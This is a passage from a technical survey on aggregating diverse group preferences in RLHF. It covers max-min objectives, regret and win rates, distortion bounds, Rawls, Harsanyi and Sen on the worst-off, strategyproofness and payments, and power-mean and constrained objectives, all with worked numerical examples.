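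A group's regret is how far it falls short of its own best result, so adding a constant to all its rewards leaves its regret unchanged. In the example, both groups' best original reward is 1, so minimizing the largest regret gives the original max-min policy, with or without the added 0.5. But doubling the minority's rewards also doubles its regret. If the policy gives C with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the majority's regret is $1-0.6p$ and the minority's doubled regret is $p$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p=5/8$. Doubling lowered the minority's true reward under the max-min objective, but here it raises that reward to 0.688 and lowers the majority's to 0.375.

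Dividing each group's regret by the difference between its best and worst rewards would also remove the unit, but it again assumes that the groups have equal stakes. Computing regret also takes more work, because the developer has to find the best policy for every group. For small groups, the estimate is probably biased upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A group with an unreliable reward model will therefore often appear to have more regret than it does.

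**Win rates** measure how often a group prefers the policy's response to one from the reference policy. They can be measured directly from people's choices, without using rewards. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its win rates, but the group's consistency still affects them, because more consistent choices move win rates further from 50%. In the example, doubling the minority's rewards lowers the probability of B from 6.0% to 4.5%.

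Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose everyone always chooses the response with the higher reward, and ties count as half a win. Always giving C and tossing a coin between A and B then both win 50% of the time for each group, even though the majority's reward is 0.6 with C and 0.5 with the coin toss.

### What the published methods use

The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm takes the minimum over the fitted rewards without normalizing them. Chakraborty and colleagues use the alignment gap, a form of regret, to argue against a single reward model, and they measure success in their 7-billion-parameter experiments by win rates. Training and evaluation therefore use different standards, and a policy that gives every group the same reward can still give them different win rates or different regret.

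Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference pairs determine each group's reward only up to a constant that can differ between groups. They argue that assuming linear rewards makes comparisons between groups well defined. This assumption can fix the numbers, but the zero point then depends on how the developer defined the features. Suppose one feature records brevity as minus the length of the response, and the minority gives it a weight of 0.5 while the majority gives it none. Recording brevity as 1 minus the length would leave every difference between responses unchanged, but it would add 0.5 to all the minority's rewards. This is the same shift that cut the minority's true reward to 0.278. Mukherjee and colleagues mention earlier work that shifts the value functions by a fixed vector, which could provide a common reference point, but they omit the shift for simplicity.

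An arbitrary offset might also explain why MaxMin-RLHF served the majority worse than the minority in the film-review experiment. If the minority's reward model happened to give lower scores, training would keep favouring the minority even when it was already better off. Ordinary estimation errors could have the same effect, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding has no normalization step either. Son and colleagues compute the worst-case weights directly from the predicted rewards, except on one dataset, where they standardized the rewards first. Wang and colleagues' MPO uses regret instead.

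Group Relative Policy Optimization standardizes the scores of the responses to each prompt, but this does not make rewards comparable between groups if the worst-off group is chosen from the raw rewards first. The standardization then affects only the size of the training step for that group. Developers may miss this and think the rewards are already normalized.

GR-DPO compares losses and not rewards, so constants cancel, but consistency still matters because of the high losses of groups whose members disagree.

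### What comparisons reveal about average welfare

Even the population average is hard to maximize from comparisons alone. Gölz and colleagues measure this difficulty by distortion, which is the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the learned policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy always matches the best one, and 2 means users may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

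In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $b$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and is the same for everyone. Suppose each user makes only one comparison, and there are many possible responses. However many users take part, no method can then guarantee a distortion below

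$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

The bound is 1.08 for $b=1$, 2.53 for $b=5$ and 5.00 for $b=10$. It grows because more reliable choices give less information about how strongly people feel. When choices are noisy, people with a weak preference often pick the other response, which indicates that their preference is weak. When $b$ is large, weak and strong preferences produce almost the same choices.

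The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. Take $b=5$, and suppose that 19.9% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response wins against any other with probability

$$0.199\times\sigma(5)+0.801\times\sigma(-0.5)=0.50.$$

All other pairs are also even, since every user is indifferent between the two responses. The data therefore look like coin tosses, whichever response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, but a method given only one comparison per user can only guess which response is special.

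Several comparisons from each user could reveal the minority, because its members choose the special response almost every time. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. Pooled win rates don't show the special response's high average utility or the minority's strong feelings, so a method has to use the pattern in each person's choices to find them.

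Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons, across the whole population. To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines above and below it. For average utilities $\bar U$, this gives

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac b4\,\bar U(\pi)-\big(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar U(\pi').$$

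If $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi'$ is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero. Rearranging shows that $\bar U(\pi')/\bar U(\pi)$ is at most the bound above. The argument also works when a KL constraint restricts both policies.

RLHF can do worse. Without a KL constraint, its policy always gives the response that won the largest share of its comparisons. Its distortion is then at most the square of the Nash learning bound, or 6.4 at $b=5$. With a KL constraint, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially in $b$.

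For example, let $b=5$ and suppose 97.5% of users give responses P, Q and R utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 2.5% give them 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve R, but the reference policy almost never produces R, so the KL constraint leaves only P and Q as realistic options. P beats R 3.0% of the time and Q beats R 3.1% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks Q slightly above P, and RLHF puts almost all the probability on Q. Q's average utility is 0.025, compared with 0.195 for P. P would beat Q in 71% of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any of these.

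### The 2026 reply

Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the reference policy's responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) covers this case for a version of RLHF that clips the fitted rewards to a fixed range before policy training. If the two distributions match, the distortion grows only in proportion to $b$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Brodkey and colleagues add the conditions that $b$ is at least 1, both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference policy, and the number of comparisons for fitting the reward is unlimited.

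When the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case is of order $bB$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. A hundredfold mismatch therefore corresponds to a $B$ of only about 4.6. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

In the example with P, Q and R, comparisons sampled from the reference policy would mostly pair P with Q, and the fitted reward would correctly favour P. The exponential result is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about where comparisons come from. A developer who collects comparisons between the reference policy's outputs is close to this favourable case, but one who reuses a dataset of other models' answers may not be.

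### What this means for the worst-off group

Low distortion does not protect a minority. In the three-response example, always giving A has the highest population average, so its distortion is 1, but the minority gets nothing. Developers can apply the same analysis within each group, as Brodkey and colleagues do with their groupwise guarantees. At $b=5$, the bound of 2.53 guarantees each group at least 39% of its own best average utility. One group may still get 39% while another gets 100%, and the bound does not identify which group gets less.

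Maximizing the average also takes less information than identifying the worst-off group. If every user compared the same pairs many times, developers could recover each user's utilities up to an additive constant, assuming the same $b$ for everyone. These constants do not affect which policy has the highest average utility, so developers could maximize the average and reach a distortion of 1. Max-min training would still need a common zero point, which the distortion model supplies by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that 0 means the same for everyone.

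Other kinds of data can make the assumption that rewards are comparable between groups easier to defend, but cannot remove it. Developers could ask every group to compare responses with a fixed alternative, such as getting no answer, and set that alternative's reward to zero. This assumes that getting no answer is equally bad for all groups, which is doubtful if only some groups have other sources of advice. Direct ratings use a scale with a stated top and bottom, and Brodkey and colleagues use people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. But a 7 from one person may not mean the same as a 7 from another, and in PRISM even the same annotator sometimes gave identical answers very different scores.

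## What priority for the worst-off group costs

Even when rewards are comparable between groups, a developer has to decide how much the better-served groups should give up for the worst-off group. Philosophers and economists debated this question about whole societies in the 1970s.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and Sen

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would agree on for their society if they did not know their own place in it, any particular facts about it, or what they themselves value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). He concluded that, once everyone's basic liberties are secure, they would judge institutions by how well the least advantaged do. One argument for this is that people who cannot estimate their chances should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place. But in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls kept the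 criterion of fairness separate from this rule for choice under uncertainty and defended the criterion on other grounds.

Harsanyi (1975), an economist who favoured maximizing average utility, argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that the maximin principle leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it in daily life would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi also rejected it as a principle of justice, because it always puts the worst-off person's interests first, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer with only a few months to gain. Under the principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who is worse off,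 although the other patient would gain far more.

Rawls answered that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that the example works just as well on a large scale, because a country also has to decide whether scarce medical care should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest. He added that it would be strange if moral principles changed above a certain number of people. He did accept maximin as an approximation for practical questions such as tax rates.

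Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, found serious faults in both maximizing the sum of utilities and maximizing the minimum. Maximizing the sum can add to a disadvantage. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. To put numbers on this, suppose the other person's utility is the square root of income and the two share an income of 1. Maximizing the sum gives the disabled person 20% of the income. Maximizing the minimum gives the disabled person 80%. Both people then have a utility of 0.447, but the sum falls from 1.118 to 0.894. Sen adds that rejecting the sum does not commit anyone to the opposite extreme, because a rule can give some weight to both claims.

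Sen also defines a stricter version of the rule, called leximin. If the worst-off people in two outcomes do equally well, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson gives a three-person example in which leximin ranks utilities of 6, 6 and 2 above 55, 5 and 2. One person loses 49 so that another gains 1, which makes Harsanyi's objection more pressing. Gibson also notes that it is unclear how leximin relates to Rawls's considered view.

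### From a society to a chatbot

The objective of Chakraborty and colleagues differs from Rawls's principle in what it measures. Rawls compared people by their share of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. Sen points out that people often wrongly attribute to Rawls a rule about the utility of the worst-off person. Max-min training compares people by how much they favour the responses, so it is much closer to that rule, and Harsanyi's examples apply to it directly.

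The argument for playing safe applies poorly here because it assumes that people don't know their chances, and developers often know roughly how large each group is. In the three-response example, someone who is equally likely to be any user has an 80% chance of belonging to the majority. Their expected reward is 0.80 if the policy always gives A and 0.545 under the max-min policy. Preferring the max-min policy then requires either strong risk aversion or a belief that the minority has a claim of its own.

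Rawls restricted his principles to basic institutions, which also weakens the case for max-min here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the parties as choosing principles for a self-contained society, which its members cannot simply leave. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can often try another one. The case is stronger when a school, an employer or a public service gives everyone the same model and no alternative.

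The max-min objective resembles a rule for institutions in one respect, because it uses a single set of weights for the whole policy and does not protect the worst-off group in every answer. Taking the minimum for each prompt would be more like the doctor's choice between two patients. But if Harsanyi is right that scale makes no moral difference, this resemblance does not justify the max-min objective.

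Harsanyi tolerated maximin in tax policy because income usually shows well enough who is worst off, so economists can use it without comparing people's utilities in much detail. This reason does not apply to reward models, which provide no similar indicator because preference pairs do not determine the zero point of each group's reward.

Rawls's publicity requirement is easier to apply to model training. He held that the members of a society should know the principles by which it works. A developer could meet this requirement by publishing the list of groups and how the training compares them, and people could then object that a group is missing. Publishing the rule would also make it easier to manipulate.

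### How much the other groups lose

In the three-response example, replacing the policy that always gives A with the max-min policy lowers the population average from 0.80 to 0.545. Each member of the majority loses 0.455 and each member of the minority gains 0.545. The max-min policy doesn't depend on group sizes, so switching to it lowers the average more when the minority is smaller.

| Minority's share | Highest possible average | Loss of average under max-min | Majority's total loss per unit gained by the minority |
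| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.055 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.255 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.405 | 15.8 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.445 | 82.5 |

Someone who thinks a minority's reward should count for up to ten times as much as the majority's would accept the max-min policy at 20% and reject it at 5%.

A simple example reproduces Harsanyi's case of a trivial gain. Let response X be worth 1 to the majority and 0.30 to a minority of 1%, and let response Y be worth 0.31 to both. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always gives Y. Compared with X, this leaves each minority member 0.01 better off and each majority member 0.69 worse off.

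A KL penalty changes what the majority loses. Suppose the reference policy gives each response half the time and $\beta=0.1$. Max-min training puts all the weight on the minority, which is nearly indifferent between the responses, so the policy gives Y only 52.5% of the time and the majority's reward is 0.64. Maximizing the population average under the same penalty would give X 99.9% of the time and raise the majority's reward to almost 1. The max-min policy therefore leaves the majority only slightly worse off than the reference policy. Compared with maximizing the average, however, it forgoes nearly all of the majority's possible improvement to raise each minority member's reward by 0.005.

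The loss disappears when the groups' preferences are compatible. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, a short, positive review was best for both groups, so it maximized both the minimum and the average.

The larger experiment, with Tulu2-7B, also shows no loss. Weighting the two groups' published win rates ten to one estimates the average for a population with that mix.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF (%) | Single reward trained at 10:1 (%) |
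| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 (simple or expert answers) | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| P2 (concise or informative) | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| P3 (friendly or unfriendly) | 57.6 | 55.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF has the higher average in all three pairs, even though nearly all the weight is on the majority. This could be due to chance, the different mixes of training data, or the single reward model's reliance on pooled choices. It cannot be a general advantage of maximizing the minimum, because no policy can have a higher average than the one that maximizes the average. A cleaner test would keep the two separate reward models and compare maximizing the minimum with maximizing a sum weighted by each group's share of users.

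Ramesh and colleagues warn that average performance may decline, but they mainly compare the worst group's results, so they do not show how large any decline is.

Giving priority to the worst-off group probably hurts the other groups most when the groups want opposite things, the worst-off group is small, and no response serves that group well. If the worst-off group's reward can hardly rise, that group stays worst off whatever the policy does, and the other groups' wishes count for little. We can't learn about such cases from experiments with simulated groups whose wishes are compatible.

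### Gaining by exaggeration

Max-min training favours whichever group appears worst off, so a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves with a small example that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

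| | Reward for response 1 | Reward for response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1, true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, reported | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true and reported | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both labelers report honestly, response 1 has the higher minimum reward, 0.5 compared with 0.375 for response 2. If labeler 1 falsely reports zero reward for response 1, that response's minimum drops to zero and the max-min objective selects response 2. Labeler 1's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

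The proof considers only policies that always give the same response. A max-min policy can also choose between responses at random, and here it would give response 1 with probability 3/7 and response 2 with probability 4/7. Labeler 1 then gets 0.64, so they still benefit from lying, but by less.

Exaggeration can also backfire. In the three-response example, the minority truly values C at 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.545 when it reports this honestly. If it reports 0.45 for C, the policy gives B more often, and the minority's true reward rises to 0.565. If it reports 0.1, the max-min policy switches to choosing A or B with equal probability, and the minority's true reward falls to 0.5. To know how much to exaggerate, the minority needs some idea of what the majority wants.

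The minority gains more from a cruder lie. If it underreports all its rewards by 0.5, its true reward rises to 0.773 and the majority's falls to 0.273. It cannot do this through ordinary comparisons, but it could if the developer set the level of each group's reward using ratings, or by asking how much better each answer is than no answer. These methods make rewards easier to compare between groups, but they also give groups a new way to manipulate the result.

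Methods that maximize a sum are open to manipulation too. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The policy then switches to a response with that feature, and average welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero. Under max-min training, overstating a group's size achieves nothing, but a few people can gain a great deal by posing as a separate group.

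### What truthful reporting costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one that no labeler can manipulate) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers. This limit holds even with unlimited data. The result assumes that each labeler's reward is a linear function of known features and that no money changes hands.

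The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that if a voting rule can select at least three options and is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins. Suppose the dictator slightly prefers response 1 to response 2, and everyone else gets almost nothing from response 1 and the maximum from response 2. The rule has to pick response 1, although response 2 would be nearly perfect for everybody. The worst-off labeler then gets almost nothing, so strategyproofness can lower the minimum as much as the average.

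Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to policies that randomize. This extension is less secure, because the voting theorem they use requires truthfulness for every strength of preference that fits a given ranking, and their construction ensures it for only one such strength.

To get around the bound, they add an assumption about the policies and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeler's reward parameters, takes the median across labelers for each feature separately, and chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable estimation errors. Using the median limits the gain from lying because a labeler who is already above it cannot raise it by exaggerating. The maximum gain from lying shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per labeler, provided those comparisons cover everything a policy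 might do. The shortfall in average welfare shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of labelers, so it vanishes only when there are many labelers and each provides a great deal of data.

The added assumption is that a policy can set each feature of its responses independently. This is doubtful for text, where more detailed answers are usually longer. The median is also a poor substitute for max-min. If 80% of labelers want more of a feature and 20% want less, the median follows the 80%, however strongly the 20% feel. Ignoring strength of preference makes the method resistant to manipulation, but that strength is often the best argument for giving a minority more weight.

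Payments can also give groups a reason to report their rewards truthfully. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study groups such as hospitals or company departments that share the cost of training one model. The provider maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every response but prefers some to others can always gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least.

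Under this scheme, each group pays an amount equal to the loss that its participation causes the others. In the three-response example, with the groups' rewards weighted by their shares and no KL penalty, the policy gives A with or without the minority, so the minority pays nothing. Without the majority, the policy would give B, which is worth $0.2\times1$ to the minority, so the majority pays 0.2. A group no longer gains by misreporting, because if it changes the outcome in its favour, it has to pay for what the others lose.

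Sun and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and ran a similar test on summaries. A group gained by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group when there were no payments, but once payments were added, honesty was the best strategy they tried in every case.

Exact payments require one additional training run per group, since the provider has to know what the model would have been without that group. Stopping these runs early saves computation and keeps honesty optimal, but some payments may become negative. Using saved checkpoints from the main run requires no extra training, but honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed.

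The scheme also requires the objective to be a sum, so that the provider can subtract one group's part. Sun and colleagues state that the scheme does not apply to the MaxMin-RLHF objective. Even if someone found payments that worked for a minimum, charging groups would make little sense for a public chatbot whose annotators are paid workers.

### Groups with harmful or mistaken preferences

If a group sincerely prefers insulting answers or wrong medical advice, its reward model records these preferences like any others, and max-min training optimizes for them when the group is worst off. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the third pair of simulated groups included people who wanted unfriendly answers, and a higher win rate for them counted as a success. Unfriendliness is fairly harmless, but the objective would treat a preference for abuse the same way. Averaging limits the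 influence of such a group if it is small, while max-min ignores group size.

In the older debate, both Harsanyi and Rawls thought that some wishes deserve less weight than others. Harsanyi speaks of giving equal initial weight to every person's "legitimate interests". Rawls puts basic liberties before any benefit to the worst-off, so a group could not demand that others lose their freedom of speech to improve its own position. Measuring people's positions by primary goods also helps with mistaken preferences, because a person's share of these goods does not depend on what that person believes. At least for questions that have a correct answer, a developer could follow this idea by comparing how often each group receives correct answers instead of how much each group likes the answers.

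Screening preferences before training requires someone to decide which ones are legitimate. Rawls's theory does not settle the hard cases because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has no rule for ranking basic liberties against each other when they conflict, such as free speech and security in cases of hate speech. Reasonable people will disagree about these cases, and democratic or judicial procedures have to decide them. A developer who screens preferences privately takes over that role and may remove the unpopular views that a max-min objective could protect. Screening individual preferences is safer than screening whole groups, since people who want one harmful thing usually want many harmless ones too.

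The other approach is to keep safety outside the comparison between groups, as a constraint. The optimistic primal-dual method mentioned in the background section treats some qualities this way, although it combines the rest in a weighted sum and not a minimum. For max-min training, the problem would become

$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\min_u R_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi)\ge s,$$

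where $S(\pi)$ is the policy's expected safety score and $s$ is the lowest score the developer accepts.

Including safety in the minimum, as if it were one more group, would not have the same effect as constraining it. Suppose that B, the minority's favourite in the three-response example, is unsafe and has a safety score of 0, while A and C score 1. The max-min policy gives B one time in eleven, so its expected safety score is 0.91, well above the 0.545 that each group gets. Safety therefore receives no weight, and the policy stays the same. Requiring an expected safety score of at least $s=0.98$ limits B to 2% of responses. The minority then gets 0.51 and the majority 0.588. The minority gets B less often but keeps its priority in the choice between A and C, so the policy still gives C the rest of the time and never A.

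## Objectives between the average and the worst case

Sen pointed out that one can reject the sum of utilities without adopting the minimum. Several rules give the worst-off group extra weight but still count losses to the other groups. The table applies them to the three-response example without a KL penalty. In that example, 80% of users belong to the majority. Response A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B is worth 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.6 and 0.5.

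| Rule | Policy | Majority reward | Minority reward | Population average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest population average | Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Nash welfare, weighted by population | A and C, half each | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Proportional to group size | A 80%, B 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Highest average with a minority floor of 0.4 | A 20%, C 80% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
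| Nash welfare, equal weights | Always C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Max-min | B 1/11, C 10/11 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

### Mixing the average with the minimum

The simplest compromise adds the two objectives together. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the largest group loss may be too conservative, and propose the following loss for GR-DPO:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi)\;+\;\chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi).$$

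Here $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights, either equal or proportional to group size, and $\chi$ sets the balance between ordinary training ($\chi=0$) and GR-DPO ($\chi=1$). The adversary picks the weights $\alpha_g$, and the total weight of group $g$ is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$. If $\mu_g$ is proportional to group size and $\chi=0.1$, a group with 1% of the data can have a weight of at most 0.109, close to the cap that Jian and Yang impose in TPO.

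The mixture also solves the problem that an evenly split group causes for GR-DPO, because the other groups' losses count again with any $\chi$ below 1. If the prompt names the group, the best policy then fits every group as well as it can. Learning may be slow, since at $\chi=0.9$ one of two equally weighted groups can have a weight of only 5%.

For rewards, the corresponding objective is $(1-\chi)$ times the population average plus $\chi$ times the minimum. In the example, the policy stays at the max-min lottery until the weight on the average, $1-\chi$, reaches about 0.57. It then switches to always C, and at about 0.69 to always A. These switches occur because the adversary can raise the minority's total weight to at most $0.2+0.8\chi$, while the lottery requires a minority weight of 6/11 and C requires at least 4/9, as calculated earlier.

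So $\chi$ gives a developer little control here. The minority's reward is 0.545, 0.5 or 0, and values in between are possible only at the exact point where two policies tie. A KL penalty would make these changes gradual. The result also depends heavily on $\mu_g$. If both groups have equal weight in the average, the policy switches from the lottery to C at $\chi = 0.91$ and never switches to A.

### Power means and Nash welfare

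A smoother family of rules takes a power mean of the groups' expected rewards:

$$W_p(\pi)=\Big(\sum_u \mu_u\,R_u(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1,\quad \sum_u\mu_u=1.$$

At $p=1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the product $\prod_u R_u^{\mu_u}$, called Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. (Nash welfare is different from Nash learning from human feedback.) *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) credits Bakker and colleagues with using this family of objectives in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards statements that people with different views could agree on.

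The next table gives the majority's and the minority's reward in the example for several powers.

| Power $p$ | Weighted by population | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (average) | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.93, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.80, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.69, 0.39 | 0.57, 0.52 |
| −6 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.545, 0.545 | 0.545, 0.545 |

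The group weights can matter more than the power. A plain average with equal weights gives the minority 0.50, which is more than it gets from a power of −1 with population weights. Zhong and colleagues weight all groups equally, so group size has no influence, as in max-min training.

A developer can train on a power mean by using a weighted sum and updating its weights throughout training. A small change in the policy changes $W_p$ in proportion to the weighted sum of the changes in $R_u$, where the weight on group $u$ is proportional to $\mu_u R_u^{\,p-1}$. Under Nash welfare with population weights, the rewards of 0.80 and 0.25 give the majority a weight of $0.8/0.80=1$ and the minority a weight of $0.2/0.25=0.8$. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the minority's weight is 4/9, the value at which A and C tie. A group's weight grows smoothly as its reward falls, whereas the worst-case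 objective gives no weight to any group that is not among the worst off.

One clear advantage of Nash welfare over the minimum is that doubling a group's rewards does not change the best policy, because it doubles the product under every policy (or multiplies it by a fixed power of two, if the weights differ). A group therefore neither gains nor loses when its members choose more consistently and so get larger fitted rewards.

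The zero point still matters. If the developer adds 0.5 to the minority's rewards in the example, the policy with the highest equal-weight Nash welfare mixes in some A, and the minority's true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards also changes the result, unlike with the average or the minimum. If all rewards rise by 1, Nash welfare with population weights selects A every time. As the constant grows, maximizing Nash welfare becomes the same as maximizing the average, because a given gain is nearly the same percentage improvement for every group.

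Power means with exponents below 1 require nonnegative rewards, but reward models often produce negative scores, so developers must choose a constant to add to the rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant large enough to make every group's expected reward positive. They note that a different constant can lead to a different policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

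The motivating example has two equally large groups and three responses. Each group has a favourite worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and the third response is a compromise worth 0.5 to both. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair of responses, so a single reward model cannot identify the compromise. With a separate reward model for each group, maximizing either Nash welfare or the minimum reward selects it. This result requires that the policy always give the same response to the same prompt. If the policy may randomize, choosing between the two favourites with equal probability also gives each group an expected 0.5, so neither rule prefers the compromise.

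Zhong and colleagues estimate the groups' rewards jointly, using a small set of shared dimensions, and judge each policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. They prove that the shortfall from the best achievable welfare shrinks at the same rate whether welfare is measured by the average, Nash welfare or the minimum. That rate depends on the group with the fewest comparisons.

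The simulation had 24 groups in three clusters with different preferences, and the policy chose among nine responses to each of three prompts. The method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than either separate or pooled reward models at every amount of data, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. Its policies also had a higher average and minimum than those trained on pooled comparisons. This supports recording which group each comparison came from, but it is not evidence for Nash welfare over max-min training, because the baseline was pooling.

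The best policies approach leximin, Sen's stricter version of max-min, as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Leximin differs from the max-min objective when nothing can help the worst-off group. Suppose a third group gets 0.1 from every response. No policy can then raise the minimum above 0.1, so if the reference policy already gives the other groups at least that much, the max-min objective with a KL penalty returns the reference policy unchanged. Leximin instead maximizes the reward of the next worst-off group, which selects the lottery between B and C. Equal-weight Nash welfare still selects C, because the third group's constant reward doesn't affect which product is largest. But if the third group could gain even 0.001, leximin would put that gain before any gain for the other groups.

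### Projection Optimization

Power means raise a practical problem. Shi and colleagues can mix policies trained for single objectives because their combined reward is a weighted sum, and a power mean is not one. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, get around this by solving a series of weighted sums. The developer first picks a level $c$ and defines a target set, which contains every combination of rewards whose power mean is at least $c$. The algorithm then looks for the policy whose expected rewards, less the KL penalty, are closest to this set. Each round has three steps:

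1. Mix the single-objective policies using the current weights.
2. Estimate the mixed policy's expected reward for each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set, and shift the weights towards the objectives that fall short of it.

Suppose the rewards are 0.8 and 0.25 and the target is at least 0.5 for both. The nearest point in the target set is (0.8, 0.5), so all the new weight goes to the second objective. The algorithm averages these weights over rounds, which prevents sudden switches between objectives.

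The result depends on $c$. Xiong and Singh prove that if the target is the minimum and $c$ is close to the best achievable minimum, the policy's minimum is close to it too. With a much higher target, the algorithm minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls, which is another compromise. If the target is 1 for both groups in the three-response example, the closest policy gives the majority 0.59 and the minority 0.51. If the target is too low, many policies meet it and the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

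Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B over seven rounds, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With $p=0.5$, it came closer to the target than three baselines in nine of ten settings, though in two of these the margin was 0.003 or less. Two baselines used fixed weights that did not depend on the target. The third trained directly on the combined reward and had to replace negative rewards with zero, which probably removed much of the training signal.

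The new method compares less favourably with MaxMin-RLHF than the paper's phrase "stable and better performance" suggests. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method had the higher minimum, 0.03 compared with −0.14. For harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum, 1.15 compared with 1.10. It also came closer to the target of 1.5 for both objectives, at a distance of 0.35 compared with 0.45.

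The method also covers groups that agree on what is helpful or harmless but disagree on how much each quality matters. Each group then has its own weights, power and target set. The developer can look for a policy that satisfies all the targets, or minimize a combined measure of how far the policy is from each one. The groups' weights need not be known in advance. Annotators can say which quality differs most between two responses, and a quality gets more weight the more often a group names it. In seven of ten tests with two groups, Xiong and Singh's method came closer to satisfying both groups than a max-min variant did. That variant took the minimum separately for each response, so its objective differs from MaxMin-RLHF's.

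### A floor for protected groups

A developer can also maximize the average on condition that a protected group gets at least a fixed reward. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study the problem

$$\max_\pi\;\big[R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_u(\pi)\ge c,$$

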